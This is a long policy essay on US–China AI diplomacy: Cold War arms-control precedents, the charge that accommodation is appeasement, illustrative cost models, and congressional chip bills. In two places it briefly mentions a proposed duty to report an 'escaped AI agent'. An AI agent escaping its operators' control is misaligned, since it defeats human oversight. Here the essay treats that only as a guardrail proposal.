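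This failure is especially worrying for AI because satellites could not distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant. It also weakens the case for relying on parallel restraint. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because he thought the United States did not need them. Soviet leaders disagreed about the weapons' value, and may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Governments considering restraint on AI should therefore not assume that a rival finds a weapon useless just because their own generals do.

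The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, as the institute says the Soviet Union did. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow cheated on a vast scale where nobody could check and built one illegal radar in plain view, but it also dismantled launchers and changed its navy's behaviour after complaints. The institute's argument is strong against promises that nobody can check, but much weaker against rules that can be checked, such as keeping a certain distance from a ship.

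Accusations of cheating can also be wrong. Reagan's directive correctly identified the secret biological programme, but it repeated a claim that the Soviet Union and its allies had used fungal toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Independent scientists later concluded that much of the supposed evidence, a yellow residue on leaves, was bee droppings. An AI agreement would need a way to investigate ambiguous evidence as well as collect it.

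In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed letting American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory, and Moscow refused within two weeks. By 1972 Moscow had promised not to interfere with satellites that took similar photographs, because it could not easily keep them away. China might likewise tolerate commercial satellite pictures of its data centres long before it let American inspectors inside. McDonnell recommends inspections that can catch cheating but reveal little else.

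The other case is a pause in nuclear testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three first hurried to finish more tests, then stopped for nearly three years. Meanwhile, experts argued over whether instruments could detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A treaty in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but still allowed underground tests. Governments that announced an AI pause months in advance might see a similar rush to finish large training runs.

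### Why détente declined

Conservatives blamed détente's failure on Soviet expansion, arguing that Moscow took advantage of a bargain that Washington kept. Moscow and its ally Cuba helped a Marxist movement win power in Angola in 1975 and sent troops and weapons to Ethiopia two years later. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, written during Carter's presidency, argues that he made matters worse by refusing to tie other agreements to Soviet conduct in Africa.

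A second explanation puts more weight on American politics. Opponents of détente attacked it for neglecting human rights and for supposedly giving the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. The timing gives this view some support, because the trade agreement collapsed in January 1975, months before Cuban troops arrived in Angola in large numbers. By the 1976 election campaign, President Ford had stopped using the word "détente". But American politics cannot explain the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, after which Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II.

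The third explanation is that the two governments had never agreed on what détente meant. Soviet leaders believed that equality entitled them to seek influence abroad, as Washington did. The United States had secretly armed Moscow's opponents in Angola and worked to push the Soviet Union out of Middle Eastern diplomacy. This third explanation covers more than the other two because it shows why both sides felt cheated. Soviet interventions then strengthened détente's critics in Washington, and the critics' success left Moscow with less to lose.

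Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union broke down before some of their specific agreements did. The hotline stayed open, and Washington kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, although the Senate had never approved the treaty. A specific AI agreement with China might also survive a much worse relationship, but there is little reason to expect it to stop the relationship from getting worse.

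### Missiles and AI models

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw on this history for AI. The most common objection to the comparison is that AI models are harder to count than missiles. A missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is, whereas an engineer can copy a model in minutes and hide it on an ordinary disk. One of the reviewed studies argues, however, that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if governments monitor chips and develop the methods in advance. Another cautions that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that released model weights have no nuclear equivalent.

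Goldsmith's objection, which Mallaby relayed to The Wire China, is that civilian and military uses overlap in AI, whereas a nuclear power station looks fundamentally different from a bomb. AI and nuclear technology do differ in this way, but less than it seems. The equipment that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

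The ABM Treaty also had to deal with the fact that the same radar could warn of an attack, track satellites or guide defensive missiles. Its negotiators restricted where radars could stand and which way they could face, because reconnaissance satellites could observe both. Similar rules would be harder to write for AI, since nobody has found an outward sign that reliably separates a dangerous model from a useful one.

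Private ownership of most leading AI systems is a less serious objection to the analogy. Governments cannot command companies the way admirals could order their captains to obey the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but they can bind companies by law. International inspectors visit privately owned nuclear plants because the governments concerned legally require access. Washington could require the same of AI laboratories, though whether it wants to is a political question.

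The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the agreement on incidents at sea was signed more than four years after the United States first proposed talks. An AI agreement that took as long might limit models no longer in use. Rules about conduct should stay useful longer than limits on capabilities. The ban on mock attacks applied to new ships as well as old ones, and engineers replaced most of the hotline's equipment without changing its purpose. A duty to report an escaped AI agent could likewise still apply as models change.

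Mallaby answers people who call China untrustworthy by pointing out that the United States made deals with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who put missiles in Cuba. He is right that the two governments reached agreements before they trusted each other, and they also did so before they had a complete system of verification. They signed SALT I in 1972, took another two years to agree how to dismantle launchers, and did not accept inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. But American satellites had already been photographing Soviet missile sites for more than a decade by 1972. The methods for checking what happens inside a data centre are much less advanced, so this precedent supports starting with modest AI rules more than it supports a treaty to halt development.

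The history also counts against Anthropic's expectation that a long American lead would help talks, at least if the talks are about limiting AI itself. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, and one study in Hatz's review attributes this to a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Moscow accepted the hotline in 1963 while still far behind in warheads, but the two countries agreed to limit their main weapons only after the Soviets had nearly caught up.

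Chinese officials may draw a different lesson from the same events. McGuire told Mallaby that they think the United States used arms control to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. ChinaFile's essay, which favours détente with China, argues that détente helped promote the Soviet reformers who later brought the system down, but acknowledges that Beijing might resist it for that reason.

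## The objection that accommodation is appeasement

In September 1938 Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, after Adolf Hitler promised that he wanted no more territory in Europe. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Jeffrey Record, a defence scholar, thinks no event has influenced American decisions about using force since the Second World War more than this one. Critics called détente appeasement, and proposals to accommodate China face the same charge.

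Critics of accommodation argue that AI concessions would strengthen a rival whose aims go beyond its current requests. They also argue that concessions would show Beijing that pressure works, alarm Taiwan and America's allies, and be impossible to reverse once the capability had spread.

### The case against concessions

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make many of these arguments in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, although the paper is about arms control rather than accommodation in general. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that Washington and Beijing want different world orders and that AI is a means of building them, so a treaty on AI would not resolve the underlying conflict. In their view, Beijing favours limits partly because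 it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and partly because it expects American courts to make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies do not.

Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control a "category error" because inspectors cannot count AI models as they count missiles. They expect China's new AI organisation, WAICO, to spread AI much as Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan, spread nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude drafted most of the section containing these arguments. They would rather deny China the inputs to AI, including chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and trained people, and they cite estimates that these Western advantages have a half-life of five to ten years.

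Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is in tension with their remedy. They say that computing power is not open to inspections or ceilings, yet their export controls would require governments to trace chips around the world and cut off disguised cloud customers. A government that could do that could already do part of what verifying a treaty requires. They can reply that export controls need only allies to cooperate, whereas a treaty also needs China to, and that is a real advantage. The nuclear precedent is good evidence against sharing powerful technology but has little bearing on a duty to report an escaped AI agent.

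Nancy Bernkopf Tucker and Bonnie Glaser made the sharpest version of the argument about weakness in a 2011 article on whether to abandon Taiwan. They predicted that appeasement would lead China to conclude that the United States "could be pressured and manipulated", and that Japan might lose faith in its alliance with Washington. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who favours a bargain with Beijing, quotes them in his 2015 article *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* and calls such arguments powerful.

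He thinks a concession damages a country's credibility on other issues if the rival sees the issues as similar or believes that one underlying change explains the country's behavior on all of them. If Beijing won looser chip controls by withholding rare earths, it could reasonably expect the same pressure to work on arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing would learn much less from a concession that Washington made for its own reasons.

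Trump gave Taiwan some cause for concern after the May summit, when he told Fox News that arms sales to the island were a "very good negotiating chip". In the Heritage Foundation paper *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) warns that delaying the sales to please Beijing would be "a grave strategic miscalculation", but also reports that senior officials insisted American policy had not changed. Even hints of a bargain could be dangerous. Charles Glaser worries that Taiwan might move towards independence while still expecting American protection, just as Beijing began to doubt that the protection would come.

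### When concessions have worked

Britain's leaders in the 1930s may have been less naive than the popular story suggests. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, define appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions intended to avoid war, at least in the short term. A government might appease a rival to satisfy it for good, to settle with a lesser enemy so that it can concentrate on a greater one, or to gain time to rearm. Ripsman and Levy argue that Britain was mainly trying to gain time. Its leaders believed that the military balance had shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Other scholars debated this reading with them the following year.

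China has more reason than the United States to buy time in AI because it is behind. Talks that slowed American laboratories while Huawei built more chips would put Beijing in Britain's position. This strengthens the objection to any deal that in practice binds only one side. The United States might want time too. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make AI much safer, but selling chips to China would not provide that time.

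Munich also shows how a concession can weaken a country in the next dispute. The Sudetenland contained most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and once Germany had them, the rest of the country was almost indefensible. A concession carries less of this risk if it gives the rival nothing it can use later.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues more boldly that yielding to one challenger can help a country deter another. Suppose a country faces two challengers in turn, and each dispute is over something worth 15. The country loses 10 in any fight, and fighting once halves what it could gain from a second fight. If it fights the first challenger, it would gain only 7.5 from a second fight and lose 10, so its threat to fight again is not credible. If it yields to the first, it could still gain 15 by fighting the second, which is more than it would lose, so the threat is credible.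 In Treisman's model, the second challenger then backs down if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the country is strong enough to win.

Treisman illustrates the point with two empires. In the 1890s Britain gave way to the United States over a border dispute in South America, partly because it had more serious rivals elsewhere. France did not conclude from this that Britain was weak. When Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and the French backed down. Seventeenth-century Spain, by contrast, fought nearly everyone to protect its reputation. Its intervention in Italy drained money from its army in the Netherlands, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks.

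The United States shares some of Britain's overstretch. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, testified in May that Washington had paused arms sales to Taiwan to keep enough munitions for its operation against Iran, although his superior, Pete Hegseth, would not connect the two. But refusing to sell China chips doesn't use up missiles or ships. Treisman's argument therefore supports compromise where American forces are overstretched more than it does looser chip controls. He also accepts that yielding makes no sense against a challenger that could destroy the country in a single round, which is what believers in a decisive AI advantage fear.

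Some rivals have gone beyond avoiding war and become friends. Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, describes how this tends to happen. A country with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them, usually a weaker one. If that rival responds in kind, the two exchange further concessions, then trade and travel between them grow, and eventually people in both countries stop thinking of each other as enemies. The process can begin only if the first country has some sign that its rival is not bent on conquest.

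Kupchan argues that the opening concession should require a sacrifice, and that it signals goodwill more clearly if it is hard to reverse, because otherwise the rival will suspect a trick. This is awkward for advocates of accommodation in AI. Their critics most fear concessions that Washington could not easily withdraw, such as letting China buy the machines that make advanced chips, but those would also be the most likely to convince Beijing of American goodwill.

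In a talk on the book, Kupchan said that half of his 20 cases failed, usually because domestic opponents blocked them. He chose cases in which rivals had at least started to reconcile, so this rate is not an estimate of the odds with China. He also found that commercial ties did not bring peace, and that trade followed once diplomats had dealt with the main grievances. This counts against Jake Werner's hope that Chinese investment would calm the relationship, and against any similar hope for chip sales. But Kupchan also found that dictatorships could be reliable partners. Brazil and Argentina, for example, were both under military rule when they began to reconcile in 1979.

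Because China's aims are uncertain, Charles Glaser proposes testing them by asking for concessions. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and in return China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept America's long-term military role in East Asia. If China refused such favourable terms, the United States would learn that China's aims probably went well beyond Taiwan, and would still have its commitment to the island.

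The Diplomat (2015) objected that Glaser expected too much from American concessions, and that such proposals had been easier to take seriously before about 2008. Glaser partly agreed. He thought Washington might once have done well to end its commitment without asking for anything in return, but that Beijing had become too assertive for that by 2015, though he called it a close decision. A more basic difficulty is that a stronger China could break the bargain later. Glaser replied that China would have no reason to if its aims were limited, but Washington would have to judge those aims before it knew what they were.

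### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation can show how much depends on the rival's aims. Suppose a government must either make a concession or stand firm. Call the cost of the concession c, and the chance that the rival's aims are limited p. If those aims are not limited, the concession causes an added loss, d. If the government stands firm, there is a chance q of a conflict that would cost k. The government should concede if

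c + (1 − p)d < qk

With c = 10, d = 60, q = 0.3 and k = 100, standing firm has an expected loss of 30. The expected loss from conceding is 10 plus 60 times the chance that the rival's aims are unlimited. This is below 30 only if p, the chance that those aims are limited, exceeds two thirds. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure p or q for China, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

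| Assumption | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 67% |
| Chance of conflict (q) is 0.2 | 83% |
| Chance of conflict (q) is 0.5 | 33% |
| Added loss (d) is 120 | 83% |
| Added loss (d) is 20 | 0% |

If d is only 20, conceding is the better choice even if the rival's aims are very probably unlimited. A government that distrusts its rival can therefore look for concessions that would do little harm if the rival's aims proved unlimited.

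The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that a concession removes all risk of conflict with a rival whose aims are limited, and that q is the same for both kinds of rival, although an ambitious one is probably more likely to fight. It treats the rival's aims as fixed, although a concession might encourage or weaken nationalists in Beijing. It also leaves out what a government can learn by waiting. Treisman summarises a model by Robert Powell in which a declining country loses some strategic advantage by delaying a fight, but may learn what its rival wants. Finally, the model includes only two choices, so it leaves out bargains like Glaser's, in which one side's concession is conditional on the other's.

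### The proposals under the test

Most guardrails easily withstand the appeasement objection because they transfer little capability. Human control of nuclear weapons serves the United States whatever China does, and an incident report reveals at most a weakness that a laboratory can fix. Limits on autonomous weapons are riskier, and Dodge and Hochberg's warning that only Americans would obey applies most strongly to them. These limits are mutual, so they do not fit Ripsman and Levy's definition of appeasement, but their mutuality is a weak defence if only one side keeps them.

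Under Rudd's managed competition, Washington would stop sending senior officials to Taipei. The danger is what Beijing and Taipei would infer from this, since it would give China no new capability and a president could resume the visits at any time. Rudd reduces the danger by asking China to hold fewer exercises around the island in return, a change everyone in the region could observe.

Chip sales transfer some capability to China, and Washington cannot recall a chip once it is sold. But a chip, unlike a fortified border region, loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear. Selling the chips in stages would reduce the risk further. If Washington sold them in three equal batches and stopped after the first because Beijing had broken its promises, the added loss in the example would fall from 60 to 20. This assumes that Beijing would offer as much restraint for the first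 batch as for all three, which it might not. Chip-making machines would fail the test more easily because they stay useful much longer.

Beijing has been reluctant to import the H200, which is surprising if it wants to exploit American concessions. But a government with large ambitions might prefer to make its own chips.

Under separate spheres of technology, Chinese companies would gain customers and revenue, but not American technology. The concession could be hard to reverse because governments are slow to change suppliers. However, the United States does not control which suppliers other governments choose, so it would concede less than it seems to by tolerating their choices.

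The case for rough parity depends most on Beijing's aims. If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, d is enormous. If d is 1,000 in the example, p would have to exceed 98 per cent, and no responsible president could be that sure. If Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead will last, d is small and parity would do little harm.

Wang Yi's rejection of "absolute advantage" does not prove that Beijing's aims are limited, since a government with unlimited aims could say the same. Glaser's method suggests asking for a commitment that such a government would be more reluctant to make, such as allowing inspections of the largest data centres in both countries. If Beijing accepted, Washington would have better grounds for believing that Beijing's aims were limited. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing also has defensive reasons to keep inspectors out.

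### The restraint reply

Restrainers answer that people who call accommodation appeasement consider the risks of conceding but overlook the risks of pursuing dominance. One such risk is the security dilemma, which Glaser (2011) thinks could bring China and the United States into conflict even if both have purely defensive aims. The political scientist Robert Ross, whom Glaser cites in his later article, blames the Obama administration's increased military and diplomatic attention to Asia for making China feel less secure and act more assertively. Kupchan, in a passage quoted by The American Prospect, argues that zones of peace form around strong countries "only when those cores withhold their power".

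In the model, q therefore depends partly on what standing firm involves. If an open bid for AI dominance raised the chance of conflict from 30 to 40 per cent, p would have to exceed one half instead of two thirds. The reply is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. China also became more assertive as its armed forces grew stronger and its leaders faced nationalist pressure at home. Glaser concluded in 2015 that China's behaviour could not show whether it was acting from fear or larger ambitions.

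The reply is also a better argument against seeking dominance than for concessions. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What* (2019) lists four American strategies towards China: accommodation, collective balancing, comprehensive pressure and regime change. Collective balancing, which relies on allies to check Chinese power, requires neither American dominance nor a bargain over Taiwan. Glaser himself would send more forces to protect Japan if Washington ended its commitment to Taiwan.

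The United States could similarly stop calling for global dominance in AI and accept mutual guardrails while keeping its chip controls and continuing to arm Taiwan. Beijing would still resent the controls and the weapons, but it would have less reason to fear that Washington wanted an AI lead to disarm China.

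## Political obstacles in Washington

A president can stop talking about AI dominance without anyone's permission, but making concessions is harder. Congress can forbid them or refuse to fund them, officials who dislike them can delay them, and the next president can reverse them.

### Chip bills in the defence act

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, every year for more than half a century, so legislators attach measures to it that might stall on their own. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and Trump had to sign it. A veto might not stop it, since Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defence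 act in January 2021.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Let American buyers purchase advanced chips before exporters could sell them to China | Passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence act |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defence act |
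| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or other monitoring of exported chips | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defence act |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making machines | Leaders agreed to attach it to the defence act |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners rent over a network | The House passed it in January 2026; the AI OVERWATCH Act has its own language on remote access |

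The GAIN AI Act failed in 2025 because Nvidia lobbied against it and the White House took Nvidia's side. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, then changed his approach. His office's announcement, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), presents the new bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", which makes it awkward for the White House to oppose. But the bill would still restrict Trump. He can now relax the Blackwell ban by rewriting a rule, as he did for the H200. If the bill became law in December 2026, he could not relax the ban that way before June 2028.

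The 30-day review may matter less than it seems. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but to block one it has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale that way. If the chip review works the same way, it will mainly delay sales and publicize them.

Congress can also block cooperation through the budget. Since 2011 a clause in annual spending laws has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government unless the agency meets special conditions. A similar clause could stop American officials from staffing an AI incident channel or the joint warning centre that Mazarr and colleagues proposed.

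The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The act's monitoring could also help inspectors verify a treaty. The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and take up to a year to impose one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits the bill allows need only be "periodic", so operators might have time to move smuggled chips before auditors arrive.

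### Bessent, Lutnick and the November rule

Trump's warmth towards Xi has not stopped him from tightening chip policy. On 16 November, the day his administration announced its rule on rented chips, he told reporters that relations with China were very good. His cabinet had been fighting over that rule. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes a meeting in the Situation Room earlier that month. There, Bessent challenged Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over his department's reluctance to designate Megaspeed, a Singapore company, as a potential security threat.

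The Commerce Department had also resisted the rule, while Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Jamieson Greer pushed for it. When the rule came out, the department, which has to enforce it, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

Trump said of Lutnick and Bessent that one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up". He defended Lutnick's delay in acting against Megaspeed, saying that earlier action could have caused a quarrel with Beijing. Bessent, apparently the one who wants a blow-up, takes a hard line on chips but has also sought guardrails. He proposed the AI incident channel and negotiates with He Lifeng.

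The dispute is a bad sign for any bargain that depends on export licences. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review licence applications and appeal decisions they dislike. If Washington promised Beijing 50,000 chips every six months, officials in several departments would have to keep approving the licences for years. The Commerce Department held up a rule that much of the cabinet wanted, and an agency that disliked a chip deal could likewise hold up its licences.

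### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed runs data centres and was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, American agents inspected its premises in Singapore, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

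The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned but was running Nvidia again by early December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators Trump had called him twice between his resignation and his return. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

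Huang told the same Senate hearing that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but said the company had obeyed the law. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to testify on 17 December.

Legislators and campaigners told Reuters that the affair had made new chip laws more likely (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Scott's support is some evidence of that, since he had not publicly backed the bills before the day of the hearing. But the pressure for new laws predated the affair. The House committee had voted in March, and by July senators planned to put all three bills in the defence act. China's embassy was already protesting then (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

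The affair probably did more harm to the case for selling chips. A politician who proposes selling them now has to explain why this is not a favour to Huang. Mallaby would have to explain the same thing, although he wants to trade the controls for a safety agreement and has no interest in Nvidia's revenue.

### Nvidia and the other companies

Nvidia is the richest supporter of looser controls, but it has less to gain from them now than its lobbying suggests. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. By December the company was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. It had also announced that many of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still argues that older American chips should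 compete abroad wherever Washington permits it.

The wider industry opposes the chip bills too. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep location tracking out of the defence act. It argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign customers. Anthropic was an exception. An AI treaty would need at least as much monitoring as the bills, so its supporters should expect the same objection.

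AI companies and investors also cite China when they oppose regulation at home. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. Transformer describes a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

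An agreement with Beijing would weaken this argument, because Chinese companies would have to follow the same rules. A company that sincerely fears falling behind should therefore prefer mutual limits to limits on American companies alone, while one that mainly wants to avoid regulation would oppose both.

Politicians who favour an agreement can also expect attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It aims partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and its advertisers could easily describe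 a treaty that way.

### Voters and the call for a ban

Polls suggest that voters are less hostile to cooperation than Congress is, though the evidence is indirect. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about 2,100 American adults whether the United States should respond to the rise of China's power with friendly cooperation and engagement, or by actively working to limit the growth of that power. Fifty-three per cent chose cooperation, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, but the question did not mention AI.

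Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults that spring to choose between two AI policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China. A fair test of support for an agreement would have to mention AI, China and what the United States would give up. Many people who like the idea of cooperation might reject it if they learned that China would get chips in return.

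Democrats made large gains in the November midterms. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, told the Huang hearing that the public had "spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action" to rein in AI. She promised to fight for it in the next Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But she also supports all three chip bills, and says she has never met an American who wants the Chinese military to use American AI. Her combination of limits at home and controls on China is closer to Amodei's plan than to Mallaby's.

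Sanders has gone further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Supporters of a ban would have to explain what would stop Chinese laboratories from continuing to develop it. They could propose an agreement with China, tighter chip controls, or both. Many people who want a ban because they fear for their jobs may have no opinion on which to choose. The midterms have strengthened demand for limits on AI, and an agreement could help meet that demand, but few politicians have yet asked voters to accept concessions to Beijing.

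### How long an American promise lasts

In their account of the May summit, quoted by Harding, Chinese officials asked both countries to "maintain policy continuity and stability". Washington's reversals in 2025 on the H20 and on Biden's worldwide chip rule give them reason to doubt that it will. On 20 November 2026 Trump said the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries, and admitted that he had not briefed his officials. That month his Commerce Department had agreed to license chips for data centres in Qatar.

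Harding calls China's appeal to keep promises ironic, given its industrial espionage and its coercion of American allies. Xi can also break a promise without asking a legislature. But he may well still be in power when a long agreement is tested, whereas Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Doubt that Washington will keep its promises reduces what Beijing will concede. Suppose Washington offers chips worth 10 units to Beijing each year for five years, in exchange for inspections that would permanently reveal secrets worth 30. If Beijing were sure of receiving the chips, the offer would be worth 50 and it should accept. If it sees a one-in-five chance before each delivery that Washington will cancel the rest, the offer is worth only about 27 and it should refuse. Beijing would accept only if it thought the yearly chance of cancellation was about 16 per cent or less. Washington could deliver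 more of the chips at the start, but its own critics fear that concession most. It is easier to trade suspensions that either side can reverse, as the two governments did with export restrictions in 2025.

American politicians sometimes encourage doubt about whether an agreement will outlast the president who makes it. In 2015, while President Obama was negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran, Tom Cotton, who later introduced the Chip Security Act, and 46 other Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

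| Form | What it takes to make | What it takes to reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | The two leaders' consent | Either leader can ignore it | The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions |
| Executive agreement | The president's approval and a report to Congress | A later president can usually withdraw | The Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| Statute | Majorities in both chambers, usually including 60 senators, and the president's signature | Another statute, though a president can enforce it weakly | The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which applied to Russia until 2012 |
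| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president can withdraw alone | The ABM Treaty |

A treaty is the hardest of these commitments to make, but a president can withdraw from one more easily than he can get a law repealed. Statutes last longest, which helps Congress keep chip controls in place more than it helps Beijing get them lifted, because a law loosening them would need votes from many senators who now want them tightened.

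Presidents cannot always choose the easiest form of agreement, because a US arms control law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit the country's weapons in a militarily significant way. A binding limit on autonomous weapons would probably need one of these, but a statement that humans should be involved in major operations would not.

Whether an agreement lasts depends less on its legal form than on whether each new president finds it useful. The Senate never voted on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, yet the agreement has outlasted the ABM Treaty by more than twenty years because both navies still want to avoid collisions.

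### What could get through

Mutual guardrails have the best chance. A president can keep humans in charge of nuclear launches and run an incident channel with existing staff, and a successor would have little to gain by abandoning either. Incident reporting by companies is more vulnerable, since the next president can immediately revoke an executive order that requires or encourages it. A statute would be safer, and Warren's promise to regulate AI suggests that some Democrats might support one.

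Rudd's managed competition could be partly carried out. A president can keep cabinet members away from Taipei but cannot stop members of Congress from going, as Pelosi's visit showed. Werner's plan to admit Chinese investment would meet stronger resistance. Harding wants officials to refuse such investments unless they clearly pose either no risk or a risk that Washington can fully control, and he lists AI and batteries among the dangerous sectors.

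A president is unlikely to announce that the United States accepts rough parity with China. Scott opened the Huang hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option", and the AI OVERWATCH Act would order the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". A president could still accept parity without saying so, by not seeking a decisive lead, but Beijing could not rely on that policy without a promise.

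Congress could also gradually weaken a tacit understanding that the United States would tolerate Chinese AI in third countries. It would have no formal agreement to reject, but it could press allies on chip-making machines or demand that foreign governments drop Chinese models.

Looser chip controls face the most opponents, and trading them for safety rules would become much harder if the defence act passes with the three bills. Trump could still license H200s, subject to the review, but he would be largely unable to offer the chips and machines that Beijing probably wants more. He might try to use this as leverage by telling Beijing that only a valuable safety agreement could persuade Congress to change the law. If Congress did change it, Beijing would have a firmer promise than any president could give alone.
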